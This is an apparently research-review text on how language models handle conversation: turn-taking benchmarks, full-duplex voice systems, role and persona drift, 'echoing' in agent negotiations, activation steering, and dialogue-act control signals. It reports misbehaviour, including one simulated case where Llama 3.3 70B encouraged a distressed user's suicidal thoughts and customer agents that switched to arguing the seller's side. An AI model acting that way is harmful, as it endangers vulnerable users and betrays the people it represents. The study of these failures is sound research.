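The models' advantage over the classifier comes from the earlier conversation. The classifier received only the identity of whoever had just spoken and a few features of the current sentence. When Fukuda and colleagues removed the earlier conversation from Qwen3-14B's input, its next-speaker score fell to 36.9, below the classifier's. Gemini's fell to 25.7, close to chance, although it still received the current words, audio and video.

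Gemini seems to have made little use of the sound and video. Removing both hardly changed its scores for addressees and changes of speaker. Its next-speaker score even rose, but that could be chance, since the two meetings had only about 220 changes of speaker. Adding a text description of where the speaker was looking raised the next-speaker score from 57.7 to 62.6, so the video contained useful information that the model had not extracted by itself.

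The human scores are probably too low. The viewers were not native speakers of English, and they had to remember the earlier talk, while the models could reread up to five minutes of it. The viewers could name several candidates. They included the right person 71% of the time but named that person alone only 47% of the time. A participant in the meeting would also know whether they were about to speak.

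### Predicting an order and keeping it

A model that predicts the next speaker from a transcript may still be unable to take part in the meeting. The transcript shows where each utterance ends, which a participant has to work out while the other person is talking. Qwen3-14B also wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and its next-speaker score dropped by three points without it. A participant has little time for such reasoning, because people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. Fukuda and colleagues had also removed short utterances that fell entirely within someone else's, which were mostly fillers and backchannels, so the test couldn't measure whether a model can tell when to say "mm-hm".

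The models were also predicting other people's behaviour, whereas a participant has to decide whether to speak, and that decision changes what everyone does next. A model might correctly predict that the project manager will answer a question, but still answer it first because its software lets it.

### Places where a listener could speak

In *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024) tested whether models could find opportunities for a listener to respond during a speaker's turn. Ordinary recordings rarely reveal these opportunities, because a listener who stays silent gives no sign that one was there. The researchers therefore played 55 turns from students' conversations to 118 people, who said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt they could respond. About 59 people heard each turn, and a gap between words counted as an opportunity if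 more than 30% of them responded there.

The models read each turn one word at a time and judged after each word whether a listener could speak. The best, GPT-4o, had an F1 of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about 15% of the places it chose were opportunities to speak, and it found about 15% of all such opportunities. A single listener wouldn't score 1 either, because a place could count as an opportunity even if only 35% of listeners chose it. The published results include scores only for models.

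In Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job*, the team attributed the result to training data that contain very little transcribed conversation. Umair and de Ruiter's later study complicates this explanation. They labelled the same recordings more generously, so that 16% of positions counted as opportunities, and used a version of F1 that penalizes false alarms more than misses. On that measure, answering yes after every word would score about 0.19. Six open models from 2024 or earlier scored no higher than 0.22 with any prompt, even when given the words that came next. Training Llama 3.1 8B on labelled examples raised the score to 0.27 at best, but the score was only 0.15 with the largest training set.

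Umair and de Ruiter then tried a method that doesn't ask the model for a judgement at all. After each word, they had the same Llama model write $K = 25$ continuations of the unfinished turn, and a second model measured how similar the continuations were in meaning. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity of continuations $u$ and $v$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much the closest matches count, the uncertainty after word $i$ is

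$$U_i = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{u=1}^{K}\log\sum_{v=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{S_{uv}}{\tau}\right).$$

The value is low when the continuations have similar meanings and high when their meanings differ. A fixed rule marked an opportunity wherever the value rose or fell unusually sharply compared with the preceding words.

The method scored 0.545 on average across 2,304 settings, and 0.385 in the worst. Two continuations per word worked about as well as 25. When the researchers applied the same rule to the model's uncertainty about the next word alone, the score was only 0.32. So a model trained mainly on writing can contain a good deal of information about where a turn might end, even though prompting the model directly doesn't elicit it. But generating continuations after every word takes a lot of computation, and nobody has yet shown that the method works in a live system.

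### Models that listen while they speak

Older voice assistants avoid much of this problem with a detector that waits for a silence and then passes the turn to the model, like the send button in a chat. *Full-duplex* models listen and speak at the same time. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Zhao, 2026) describes Gander, an openly released model that combines the user's input and its own output into a single sequence of short chunks, so it keeps taking in speech while it speaks. OpenAI brought the approach to ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live (Sweezy, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*). GPT-Live replaced a turn-based voice mode that had 150 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026).

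Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test described in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), measures how often a model takes the turn in four situations. The model should take the turn when the user finishes or interrupts, but not when the user only pauses or gives a backchannel. A later version of the test adds background speech and users who talk to someone else.

A model that always stops talking when it hears a voice can do well on some of these tests, because it will handle every interruption correctly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Same Words, Different Actions*, therefore built pairs of Chinese examples in which the user says the same words over the system's speech, but the earlier conversation differs, so that the system should give way in one and continue in the other. The system gets credit only if it decides both correctly, so always giving way scores zero and random guessing scores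 25%. They found that testing interruptions alone can greatly overstate how reliably a system takes turns.

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems on their recordings. The table shows how well five of them recognized the end of a turn and how often they mistook a pause within a turn for its end.

| System | Endings found | Pauses mistaken for endings | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence detector | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
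| OpenAI, detector that also considers meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

Voice activity projection, a specialized method that continuously predicts who will be speaking in the next moments, had the best balance between starting early and not reacting to pauses. No system started nearly as early as people do without also reacting to many pauses.

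Gemini and Moshi, an open full-duplex model from 2024, took a harder test than the others. They had to reply aloud, so their delays include the time it took to produce speech. Each also replaced one speaker in a recorded conversation. The other speaker's recorded replies were to the original partner, so the exchange must often have stopped making sense. This may have contributed to the low scores, especially for Moshi, which gradually fell silent in long sessions.

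With shorter recordings, Moshi had the opposite fault. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) used episodes with about three minutes of earlier conversation, while a whole TurnBench conversation lasts nearly twelve. Moshi began speaking within a second at least 95% of the time, even after turns that called for reflection, when people did so only 12% of the time. The length of a test can evidently affect whether a model seems too eager or too quiet.

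The best of the eleven systems tested, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. This score depends on many choices about how to model good timing, so simple counts are easier to interpret. When a speaker invited a backchannel, people gave one during the speaker's turn 63% of the time. The open model PersonaPlex did so 14% of the time, and every other system did so less than 6% of the time.

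Systems also have trouble with backchannels from the user, because a "yeah" can be a sign of listening or the start of an interruption. In TurnBench, OpenAI's silence detector reacted in a median of 184 milliseconds but mistook 46% of backchannels and noises for interruptions. Voice activity projection took about a second to react, but it made this mistake 11% of the time and caught 94.5% of the real interruptions. A second may not be too slow, since the people in the recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after being interrupted.

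### Different conversations, different timing

Good timing also depends on what a conversation is for. A tutor should give a student time to think, while a negotiator may cut in. In *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured preferences about timing in three cooperative settings (tutoring, planning and interviews) and three competitive ones (negotiation, persuasion and social chat with some rivalry).

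They had GPT-4.1 turn written dialogues into speech-like text and helped it with simple rules to mark places where a listener might react. People then saw the user's words appear a piece at a time. At each marked place, they chose whether the AI should keep listening, give a backchannel or take the floor. Five people judged each place, and Kim and colleagues kept their disagreements. If three chose listening and two a backchannel, the target was 0.6 for listening, 0.4 for a backchannel and 0 for taking the floor. They then trained Qwen3 models to bring their own probabilities, $P_M$, close to these human ones, $P_H$, by minimizing

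$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_H \,\|\, P_M) = \sum_a P_H(a)\log\frac{P_H(a)}{P_M(a)}.$$

The training set had only 20 dialogues per setting, with 1,395 marked places in total.

People wanted the AI to take the floor 5.6 percentage points more often in competitive settings than in cooperative ones, and to give backchannels 5.3 points less often. With only a prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's rates differed by about one point between the settings. After training on Switchboard and then on the human judgements, it took the floor 5.2 points more often in competitive settings and gave backchannels 6.2 points less often.

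On average, models trained only on the 120 judged dialogues came closer to people's preferences than models trained only on 2,400 Switchboard dialogues. This is partly because Switchboard records what callers did, while the judges said what they wanted from an AI.

The best result in social chat was a divergence of 0.383. Again, this should be compared with the divergence expected from chance variation in the votes, not with zero. With three options and only five votes per place, that is roughly $(3-1)/(2 \times 5) = 0.2$, and less where nearly everyone agrees.

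Kim and colleagues then used the method to generate 1,623 hours of spoken dialogue and trained six versions of PersonaPlex on it, one for each setting. Listeners rated the naturalness of these versions' turn-taking 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the original PersonaPlex and 3.48 for Moshi. The gain is small, and it may not come from the human judgements, because the comparison didn't include a PersonaPlex trained on dialogues generated without those judgements. Because each version handled only one setting, none had to recognize which kind of conversation it was in. The original judges had also read only the words, so the training targets took no account of tone or pauses.

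### A classmate or an AI

The tests so far use recordings, isolated moments or simulated users. But in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues observed live conversations in late 2025. They had 78 university students of German look for differences between two pictures of a haunted house, once with a classmate and once with OpenAI's gpt-realtime.

| Measure for each student | With a classmate | With the AI |
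|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Share of the time spent speaking | 48% | 37% |
| Delay before the student replied | 0.32 s | 0.61 s |
| Share of the student's turn spent pausing | 15% | 12% |

The conversations with the AI were also shorter, but that doesn't explain the difference in turns, since students took about 5.2 turns a minute with a classmate and 2.2 with the AI. The partner may not be the only cause. Classmates met in person or on Zoom and each had a picture, while the AI communicated only by voice and worked from a written description.

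Scheinberg and colleagues interpret the shorter pauses as a sign that students spoke more fluently with the AI, but the software may partly explain them. It treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn, and the researchers counted only pauses of at least 300 milliseconds. Any pause long enough to count was long enough for the AI to take over, which would end the student's turn at that pause. This can't have happened at every pause, since students' turns were longer with the AI.

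The researchers had told the AI to keep each turn to one or two sentences and give students time to respond, but it still took up more of the conversation than a classmate did.

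## Do models keep to their own role in the conversation?

A model can take its turns at the right moments but still speak in the wrong role, as when a model playing a counsellor's client starts advising the counsellor. Researchers call a model's gradual departure from its assigned role *role drift*, or *persona drift* when the role is a particular character. These terms cover three failures that can have different causes.

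A model simulating a user can start to help like an assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A model trained to be helpful may give one, even though a person who needed to ask wouldn't know it. On 2,000 such questions, UserLM-8b, which was trained on real users' turns, kept to the user's role better than assistant models prompted to play users.

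An agent can also take over its partner's role. In an example from *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a hotel's agent confirmed a booking to a customer's agent. The customer's agent confirmed the same booking back and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

A model can also keep to its own turns while the traits of the character it is playing fade. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) had three models play sarcastic and cold characters for 100 turns. The sarcastic characters became less hostile, especially when DeepSeek and GPT played them, and the cold ones became warmer in all three models. Each model moved towards the way it behaves without a character.

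These failures can be hard to tell apart. When a model playing a client gives advice, it may be falling back on an assistant's habits or copying the counsellor, and the words would be the same either way. Most experiments can't easily separate the two because they pair a client or customer with an adviser or seller, whose job resembles an assistant's.

### Buyers who talk like sellers

Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term *echoing* for when a model takes over its partner's role. They had pairs of models negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. The customer's agent had a private budget and wish list, while the seller's agent had private prices and an incentive to earn more. The researchers paired each of 22 customer models with each of three seller models, for 66 configurations. Some of the 22 were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Including a fourth domain,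 in which a patient consults a doctor, the study covers more than 2,500 conversations.

GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for echoing, in which one agent speaks from the other's role. It was given a description of both roles and a list of warning signs, such as a customer who says "our hotel offers". It identified any agent that had echoed and the message where this first happened.

Shekkizhar and colleagues report that human reviewers checked 150 conversations and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them. The detailed scores they report exactly fit a sample of 90 conversations, half of which GPT-4o had flagged for echoing. In that sample, the reviewers confirmed 39 of the 45 flagged conversations and found echoing in 2 of the other 45. At those error rates, a reported rate of 33% would correspond to a true rate of about 31%, so GPT-4o's mistakes matter mainly for models that rarely echo.

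Three other models flagged echoing in 38% to 46% of the same conversations, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that their rates may be too low. The human check doesn't support that, because by the same calculation people would find echoing in about 27% of those conversations.

In the three sales domains, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across the domains, and GPT-5 in only 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate varied widely, from 58% for cars to 25% for hotel rooms and 17% for supplies. Larger models didn't reliably echo less, since the small open model Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of only 11.5%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

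Reasoning before each reply helped little. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and non-reasoning models in 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In one case, a customer's agent wrote in its reasoning that it was a customer agent, then replied with a supplier's proposal, including prices and delivery terms. Explicitly telling agents to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing somewhat.

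Echoing was much rarer in the medical consultations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps models keep their roles. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, as its rate rose to 30%. In a conversation run with another model, the patient's agent interpreted its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like".

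A completed deal is weak evidence that the agents kept to their roles. About 93% of conversations ended successfully, and the study looked for echoing only in those. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a camera. The customer's agent replied like a salesperson, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted. The role reversal saved the customer $1,000, but in other conversations it could just as easily cost money.

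The first echoing message came at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that the role instruction loses influence as the conversation gets longer. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so echoing usually began near the end, when the agents had a deal to confirm. In several of the published examples, the customer's agent takes over the seller's role just as the two are settling the deal. Testing negotiations in which the deal comes later would show whether echoing is caused by the length of the conversation or by the closing of the deal.

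The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in two fields for every reply, first a short description of its own role and then the message, which reduced echoing to 9%. This figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not combine this format with the tools they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed most, so the apparent fall from 70% to 9% in the headline figures does not compare the same set of models.

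In another remedy that failed, the software added the role instruction to the agent's own last message in the conversation history every few turns. Some agents then treated the instruction as part of how they talked and wrote it into their replies, even while still speaking as the hotel.

### Can models tell two speakers apart?

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) found a good deal of copying by models, but also evidence that echoing is not simply a matter of copying whatever the model has just read.

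In one study, 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 continued everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. From the sixth turn on, the model replaced one of the two speakers. Its turns were often more similar to the partner's latest turn than the original speaker's had been. The increase in similarity was statistically significant for turn length in 62.5% of the combinations of model and corpus, and for reused words in 79.2%.

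Blevins and colleagues then compared the first turn each model wrote with each of the five human turns before it. On most measures, the similarity rose and fell from turn to turn, as it did for people. If the models had copied only recent text, it should have decreased steadily with distance. The model's turn was more like earlier turns by the speaker it was replacing than the partner's, so the models were adapting differently to the two speakers. The exception was proper nouns, which the models took mainly from the latest turn.

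This is evidence that models can distinguish between roles, but not that they can keep to them. The comparison covers a single turn after five turns written by people, long before echoing usually began in the sales conversations. Some of the alternation could also come from the different tasks of the two sides, since an interviewer's questions resemble one another whoever asks them. Blevins and colleagues do not settle whether models would keep the speakers distinct in an open-ended conversation with nobody to imitate.

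### Labels, assistant habits and feedback

If models can distinguish between two speakers, something else must make them change sides. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, propose three explanations.

One reason a model may switch roles is that the software labels the conversation in a confusing way. A chat model receives each message with a label, usually "user" or "assistant", and is trained to write the assistant's next message. Suppose two models playing a client and an adviser share one transcript, in which the client's lines are labeled "user" and the adviser's lines "assistant". When the client's model has to write the next line, the adviser's lines look like its own, so it may continue as the adviser.

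Another explanation is that assistant training makes the model playing the client return to the helper's role. Developers reward models for giving suggestions, explanations and support, and rarely for convincingly playing someone who needs help. As the conversation goes on, more helpful replies also build up in the model's context, which may lead it to reply the same way.

The last explanation is feedback between the two models. If the client gives one piece of advice, that advice becomes part of the text that both models continue. The adviser may then reply like a client, which makes the client's next slip more likely.

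Luo and Laban's remedy addresses the labels. Their software stores each line under its real speaker, then relabels the conversation for whichever model is about to write. For model $i$ and a line by speaker $s$, the label is

$$\phi_i(s) = \begin{cases}\text{SELF} & \text{if } s = i,\\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The wording and order of the lines stay the same. Luo and Laban compared this method with an ordinary shared transcript, using every pairing of three models. The client's model played an invented person with a problem, such as confusing finances, and the other model responded. Human annotators then looked for conversations in which at least one message suited the other role better. With the ordinary transcript, they found these shares:

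| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

After relabelling, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing. A language model used as a judge still flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, depending on the pairing. On average, its rate fell from 33% to 11%.

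The published data can't settle whether the judge or the annotators were right. Luo and Laban's comparison of the two appears to cover only 50 conversations, seven of which were free of echoing. The judge flagged one of those seven, but seven conversations are too few to estimate how often it raises false alarms. Luo and Laban hid the judge's verdicts from the annotators, but don't mention hiding which method had produced each conversation. The remedy very probably reduces echoing substantially, though perhaps not to zero.

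Of the three explanations, the experiment directly tests only the one about labels. It can't show what assistant training contributes, because all the models had been through it. It also didn't replace one speaker with a fixed script, which would have broken any feedback. Luo and Laban argue that clear labels would weaken the feedback too, so the remedy's success doesn't count against the feedback explanation.

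But confusing labels can't be the whole cause. In the sales study, each agent had its own version of the conversation, and the code for the failed reminder looks for the agent's own last message under the label "assistant". So the customer's agent apparently had its own lines marked correctly, but many customer agents still began acting as sellers. The word "assistant" may have encouraged them to switch roles. Luo and Laban's labels show clearly who is speaking and also remove that word, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. A third condition, with each model's own lines correctly marked as the assistant's, would separate them.

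The table also shows that echoing depends on which side a model plays. Echoing occurred in at least 57% of conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the client, compared with 12% and 9% when it was the responder to each of the other two models. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise found that customers echoed more than sellers. A pull towards the assistant's role would produce this difference, as would labels that are confusing only for the client, but mutual copying alone would not.

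One of Luo and Laban's examples fits the pull towards the assistant's role especially well. The client, overwhelmed by financial planning, asks the responder whether it has thought about creating a budget. Ten turns later, the client tells the responder, "I'm here for you." The responder had instructions to be casual and not to sound therapeutic, so the client is unlikely to have picked up this tone only from the responder.

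### Measuring the user's role inside a model

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) for the pull towards the assistant's role. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B.

They took 720 real conversations between users and assistants, spread evenly over 24 kinds of task. For each one, the model wrote a reflection from the user's point of view and another from the assistant's. The two reflections concern the same conversation, so subtracting one set of activations from the other should remove most of what relates to the topic. If $h(d,\text{user})$ and $h(d,\text{assistant})$ are the activations at the start of the two reflections on conversation $d$, the *user role vector* is the average difference

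$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big).$$

The vector gives a direction in the space of possible activations. Projecting a simulator's activations onto it measures how far the model is towards the user's side while it writes. Researchers can also *steer* the model by pushing its activations $h$ in that direction during writing:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

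The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Jeong and colleagues went up to 0.3, because stronger steering damaged the text.

To see how the vector relates to assistant bias, they compared it with the directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most of these directions pointed away from the user's side, especially those for being accommodating, rational and cooperative. The opposition was consistent but modest, so the user's role is not simply the reverse of the assistant's.

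Steering had a strong effect on single messages. Jeong and colleagues asked the model to write a request for help with a given goal, without telling it to act as a user. Another model rated the requests from 1 to 5 on how brief and informal they were and how gradually they gave information. The strongest steering at the model's best layer raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. A request for help with flat-pack furniture went from one long sentence listing manuals, parts and tools to a greeting and a short question.

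In whole conversations, the gain was much smaller. The model played a struggling student in maths tutoring sessions, and a judge rated its similarity to the real student from 1 to 5. Steering raised the score from 2.61 to 2.73. All of the gain came from writing style, and the score for how students behaved didn't change. Without any steering, the score rose to 3.50 when the prompt described the student, including the usual message length, and asked the model to reason first.

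The shares of messages that contained four kinds of behaviour show why the score for conduct stayed the same:

| Behaviour | Real students | Unsteered model | Steered model, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it also made the student doubt and make mistakes too often. Clarifying questions stayed at twice the human rate. The average distance from the human rates rose from 16 to 19 percentage points.

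Similarly, steering made the simulated user more likely to leave a conversation but no better at judging when. In 735 real chats, each of which ended after eight turns, Jeong and colleagues asked the model after every turn whether the user would give up. With the strongest steering, the model predicted that the user would leave in 67% of chats, up from 48% without steering. It chose the right turn in 4.4% of chats with or without this steering, and in at most 5.9% with weaker steering. Picking one of the eight turns at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

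Steering a model towards the user's role in general can make it worse at imitating a particular user. When the prompt described one student's writing style, strong steering made the models sound more like users in general but lowered their similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20.

The vector may be more useful for measurement. Without steering, simulators with higher activation along it tended to resemble real students more, with a correlation of 0.43 overall and 0.31 after accounting for message length. The correlation with conduct was only 0.20. Another limit is that detailed instructions about writing style lowered the activation in a separate test, although profiles of individual students made the simulators in the tutoring test much more realistic.

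In that separate test, activation on the user's side fell as conversations went on, whatever the prompt contained. The assistant's lines came from recorded conversations and could not adapt to the simulated user's slips, so the decline doesn't require feedback between two models. The simulated user's context still contained more and more assistant replies, which is consistent with a pull towards the assistant's role.

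### When the assistant loses its own role

Models don't always return to the assistant's role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) show in *The Assistant Axis* that models already acting as assistants also drift out of it. They had three open models play hundreds of characters and averaged the activations for each character. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at the assistant end of this axis, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

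Conversations about coding and other practical tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. The models moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within their normal range along the axis prevented this. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model to the assistant's role but "only loosely tethers" it there.

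Models may also drift from their role in very long practical sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at different points in coding sessions, one of which ran to 1,242 turns. Drift was common, but its size varied greatly between models, and some hardly drifted.

Models may drift towards the assistant's role and away from it for the same reason. If trained assistants keep some of a base model's tendency to infer the next speaker from the conversation, they would infer someone from the hotel after a long exchange about bookings, and a close companion after a long exchange about despair. The conversation would gradually outweigh the instruction at the start. Ko and Geiping discuss a related idea for models that talk only to each other, whose character may settle into whatever training has reinforced most.

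### What to say in a reminder, and when

A model can fail to act on its role description even when the full description is in its context. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied continuously running agents with a persona named Paul. After a conversation with a person, the agent passed all 46 tests of its identity. When a single automated check-in replaced that conversation, all ten sessions showed some failure. In eight, the agent visibly separated itself from Paul. One agent treated an attempt to bring it back as a conversation between the user and Paul that didn't involve it. When the message didn't mention Paul's name, the agents behaved normally, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly.

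In other cases, models answer direct questions about their role correctly while their behaviour drifts. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite earlier experiments in which models described their persona consistently when asked but showed less and less of it in conversation. Luo and Laban also asked the client directly about its values, ways of coping and motivation during the conversation, and found that relabelling made the answers change less. The effect was small for some questions and, given the earlier experiments, such answers may look stable even when the client no longer talks like the same person.

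Leins and colleagues therefore rated behaviour. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 28 turns. After every four turns, the same four models rated 18 symptoms in those turns, which gave a total score from 0 to 54.

The experiment compared three kinds of message to the model playing the student. The first was a general reminder to follow its persona, and the second repeated the whole persona description. The third was a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness, written by a separate model after comparing the student's latest symptoms with the initial ones. Messages came either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its starting level. The student model saw each message only while writing its next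 reply.

| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| General reminder | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| General reminder | after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

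Sending reminders only when the model drifted had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The model typically received four or five reminders instead of three, because the score crossed the threshold so often. This approach also can't correct the model until it has started to drift out of character.

The content of the message made more difference. Repeating the description worked somewhat better than a general reminder, and a specific instruction worked far better than either. The 87% covers only the period after the first messages could take effect, and much of the decline came before then. Over the whole conversation, specific instructions reduced the decline in the score by about 61%, from 19.9 points without any messages to 7.7.

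The effect of a reminder was also brief. With the fixed schedule, the score changed by less than one point on average in stretches that followed a reminder or a repeated description, and fell by about five points in other stretches. Part of this difference comes from the steep early decline, before the first of these messages. The difference may still help explain why stating the role before every reply worked well against echoing.

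The specific instructions had an advantage over the other messages because the model that wrote them had the student's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used for the final result. The student may therefore have learned to display those symptoms without becoming a more faithful character overall. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this. They also didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule.

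The study also had no human students for comparison, so it is unknown how the score should change over a conversation. The prompt asked the student to talk about difficulties at school. A real student might mention most of them early on, such as forgotten homework, and then change the subject rather than bring up a new one every four turns. Some of the measured drift may therefore be normal in conversation, and a model whose score stayed at 27 throughout could be less like a person than one whose score fell.

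## Does telling a model its next dialogue act bring it closer to human order?

To reply, a speaker has to choose the next dialogue act (*selection*) and then produce an utterance that performs it (*realization*). When a client says that their sister has stopped speaking to them, a counsellor might select a question and realize it as "Did the two of you quarrel?"

A chatbot normally selects the dialogue act and produces the words in one step, so nobody outside the model can see or correct its selection. Many older dialogue systems had a separate component that selected the act and passed it to the one that produced the words. A *control signal* restores this separation with an explicit instruction from outside the model, usually in the prompt, that names the next act. Steering instead changes the model's activations.

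Let $\pi(a \mid c)$ be the probability that the controller selects act $a$ after conversation $c$, and $R(b \mid a, c)$ the probability that a model told to perform $a$ actually performs $b$. The acts that end up in the conversation then have the distribution

$$q(b \mid c) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid c)\, R(b \mid a, c).$$

Suppose people acknowledge what they hear in 20% of their replies, and the controller tells the model to do so at the same rate. If the model gives advice instead half of those times, and never acknowledges when told to do something else, only 10% of its replies will be acknowledgements. The controller has to select the right acts and the model has to carry them out, but several of the best-known studies test only one of these steps.

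### A travel agent with two prompts

In *Meta-control of Dialogue Systems Using Large Language Models*, Shukuri, Ishigaki and colleagues (2023) describe an android robot they entered in a competition as a travel agent. It had ten minutes to plan a customer's trip. Fixed rules handled the introduction and closing, and GPT-4 handled the rest using two prompts.

The longer prompt, of 146 lines, controlled the flow of the dialogue by listing steps for GPT-4 to follow: ask about the customer's hobbies, express pleasure at the answer, return to the main topic, ask what experiences the customer wanted in Kyoto, and eventually confirm a plan. GPT-4 could reorder or skip steps to suit the customer. It could also output a single digit to make the software show pictures, propose a plan or end the conversation.

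The shorter prompt controlled turn-taking. GPT-4 rated how likely the customer was to keep speaking, on a four-level scale, and the software used the rating to control the speech recognizer so that the robot wouldn't interrupt.

GPT-4 still did much of the selecting in this system, because the script listed acts for the whole conversation and left the model to decide which one to perform next. Shukuri and colleagues report that the system worked as they had intended, but they give no figures and do not compare it with GPT-4 without the prompts or with a human travel agent. Their work shows that such a system can be built, but it doesn't establish that the system talks in a more human order.

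### Giving the model the right act

In *On the Controllability of Large Language Models for Dialogue Interaction*, Wagner and Ultes (2024) measured the effect of a control signal by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B write the information service's replies to visitors in MultiWOZ.

Without a control signal, the prompt contained the conversation so far and database entries for all the available options. The control signal replaced those entries with an instruction that named the next act and the facts that went with it. In one case, the instruction was to inform the visitor about a restaurant called Royal Spice in the north.

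A classifier then assigned one of 28 acts to each of 3,630 replies. Wagner and Ultes also calculated BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human one.

| Measure | GPT-3.5, no signal | GPT-3.5, signal | Llama 3, no signal | Llama 3, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with the recorded act | 35% | 58% | 23% | 45% |
| BLEU | 45.3 | 53.9 | 10.6 | 52.7 |
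| BLEU, without restaurants | 45.4 | 53.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 |

With this many replies, gains of more than twenty percentage points can't be due to chance. But naming the act may not be their only cause, and the experiment covers only half of the problem.

Wagner and Ultes took the control signal from the corpus, so it always matched the act that the human operator had performed. In terms of the formula above, they made selection perfect and measured realization. A working system would have to select the act on its own, and its selection mistakes would lower the scores.

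The signal also included facts. In one conversation, the operator told the visitor that a hotel booking for Tuesday had failed. GPT-3.5 confirmed the booking when it didn't have the signal, but apologized and asked for other dates when it did. The database listed hotels, but without the signal the prompt apparently contained nothing to indicate that this booking had failed, so the model had little reason to apologize. A fairer test would give the model the same facts in both conditions and name the act in only one.

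The two prompts also differed greatly in length. For restaurants, Llama 3 without the signal produced only gibberish, a string of punctuation marks and short words. Some of its improvement with the signal therefore comes from leaving the long database out of the prompt.

The classifier labelled only 75% of human replies correctly, so even a perfect copy of the operator would score about 75%. If it is equally accurate on models' replies and rarely assigns the recorded act by mistake, GPT-3.5's true rates would be about 47% (0.35/0.75) without the signal and 77% (0.58/0.75) with it. Labelling errors may therefore hide part of the gain. The classifier also gave each reply only one act, although operators and models often perform several at once.

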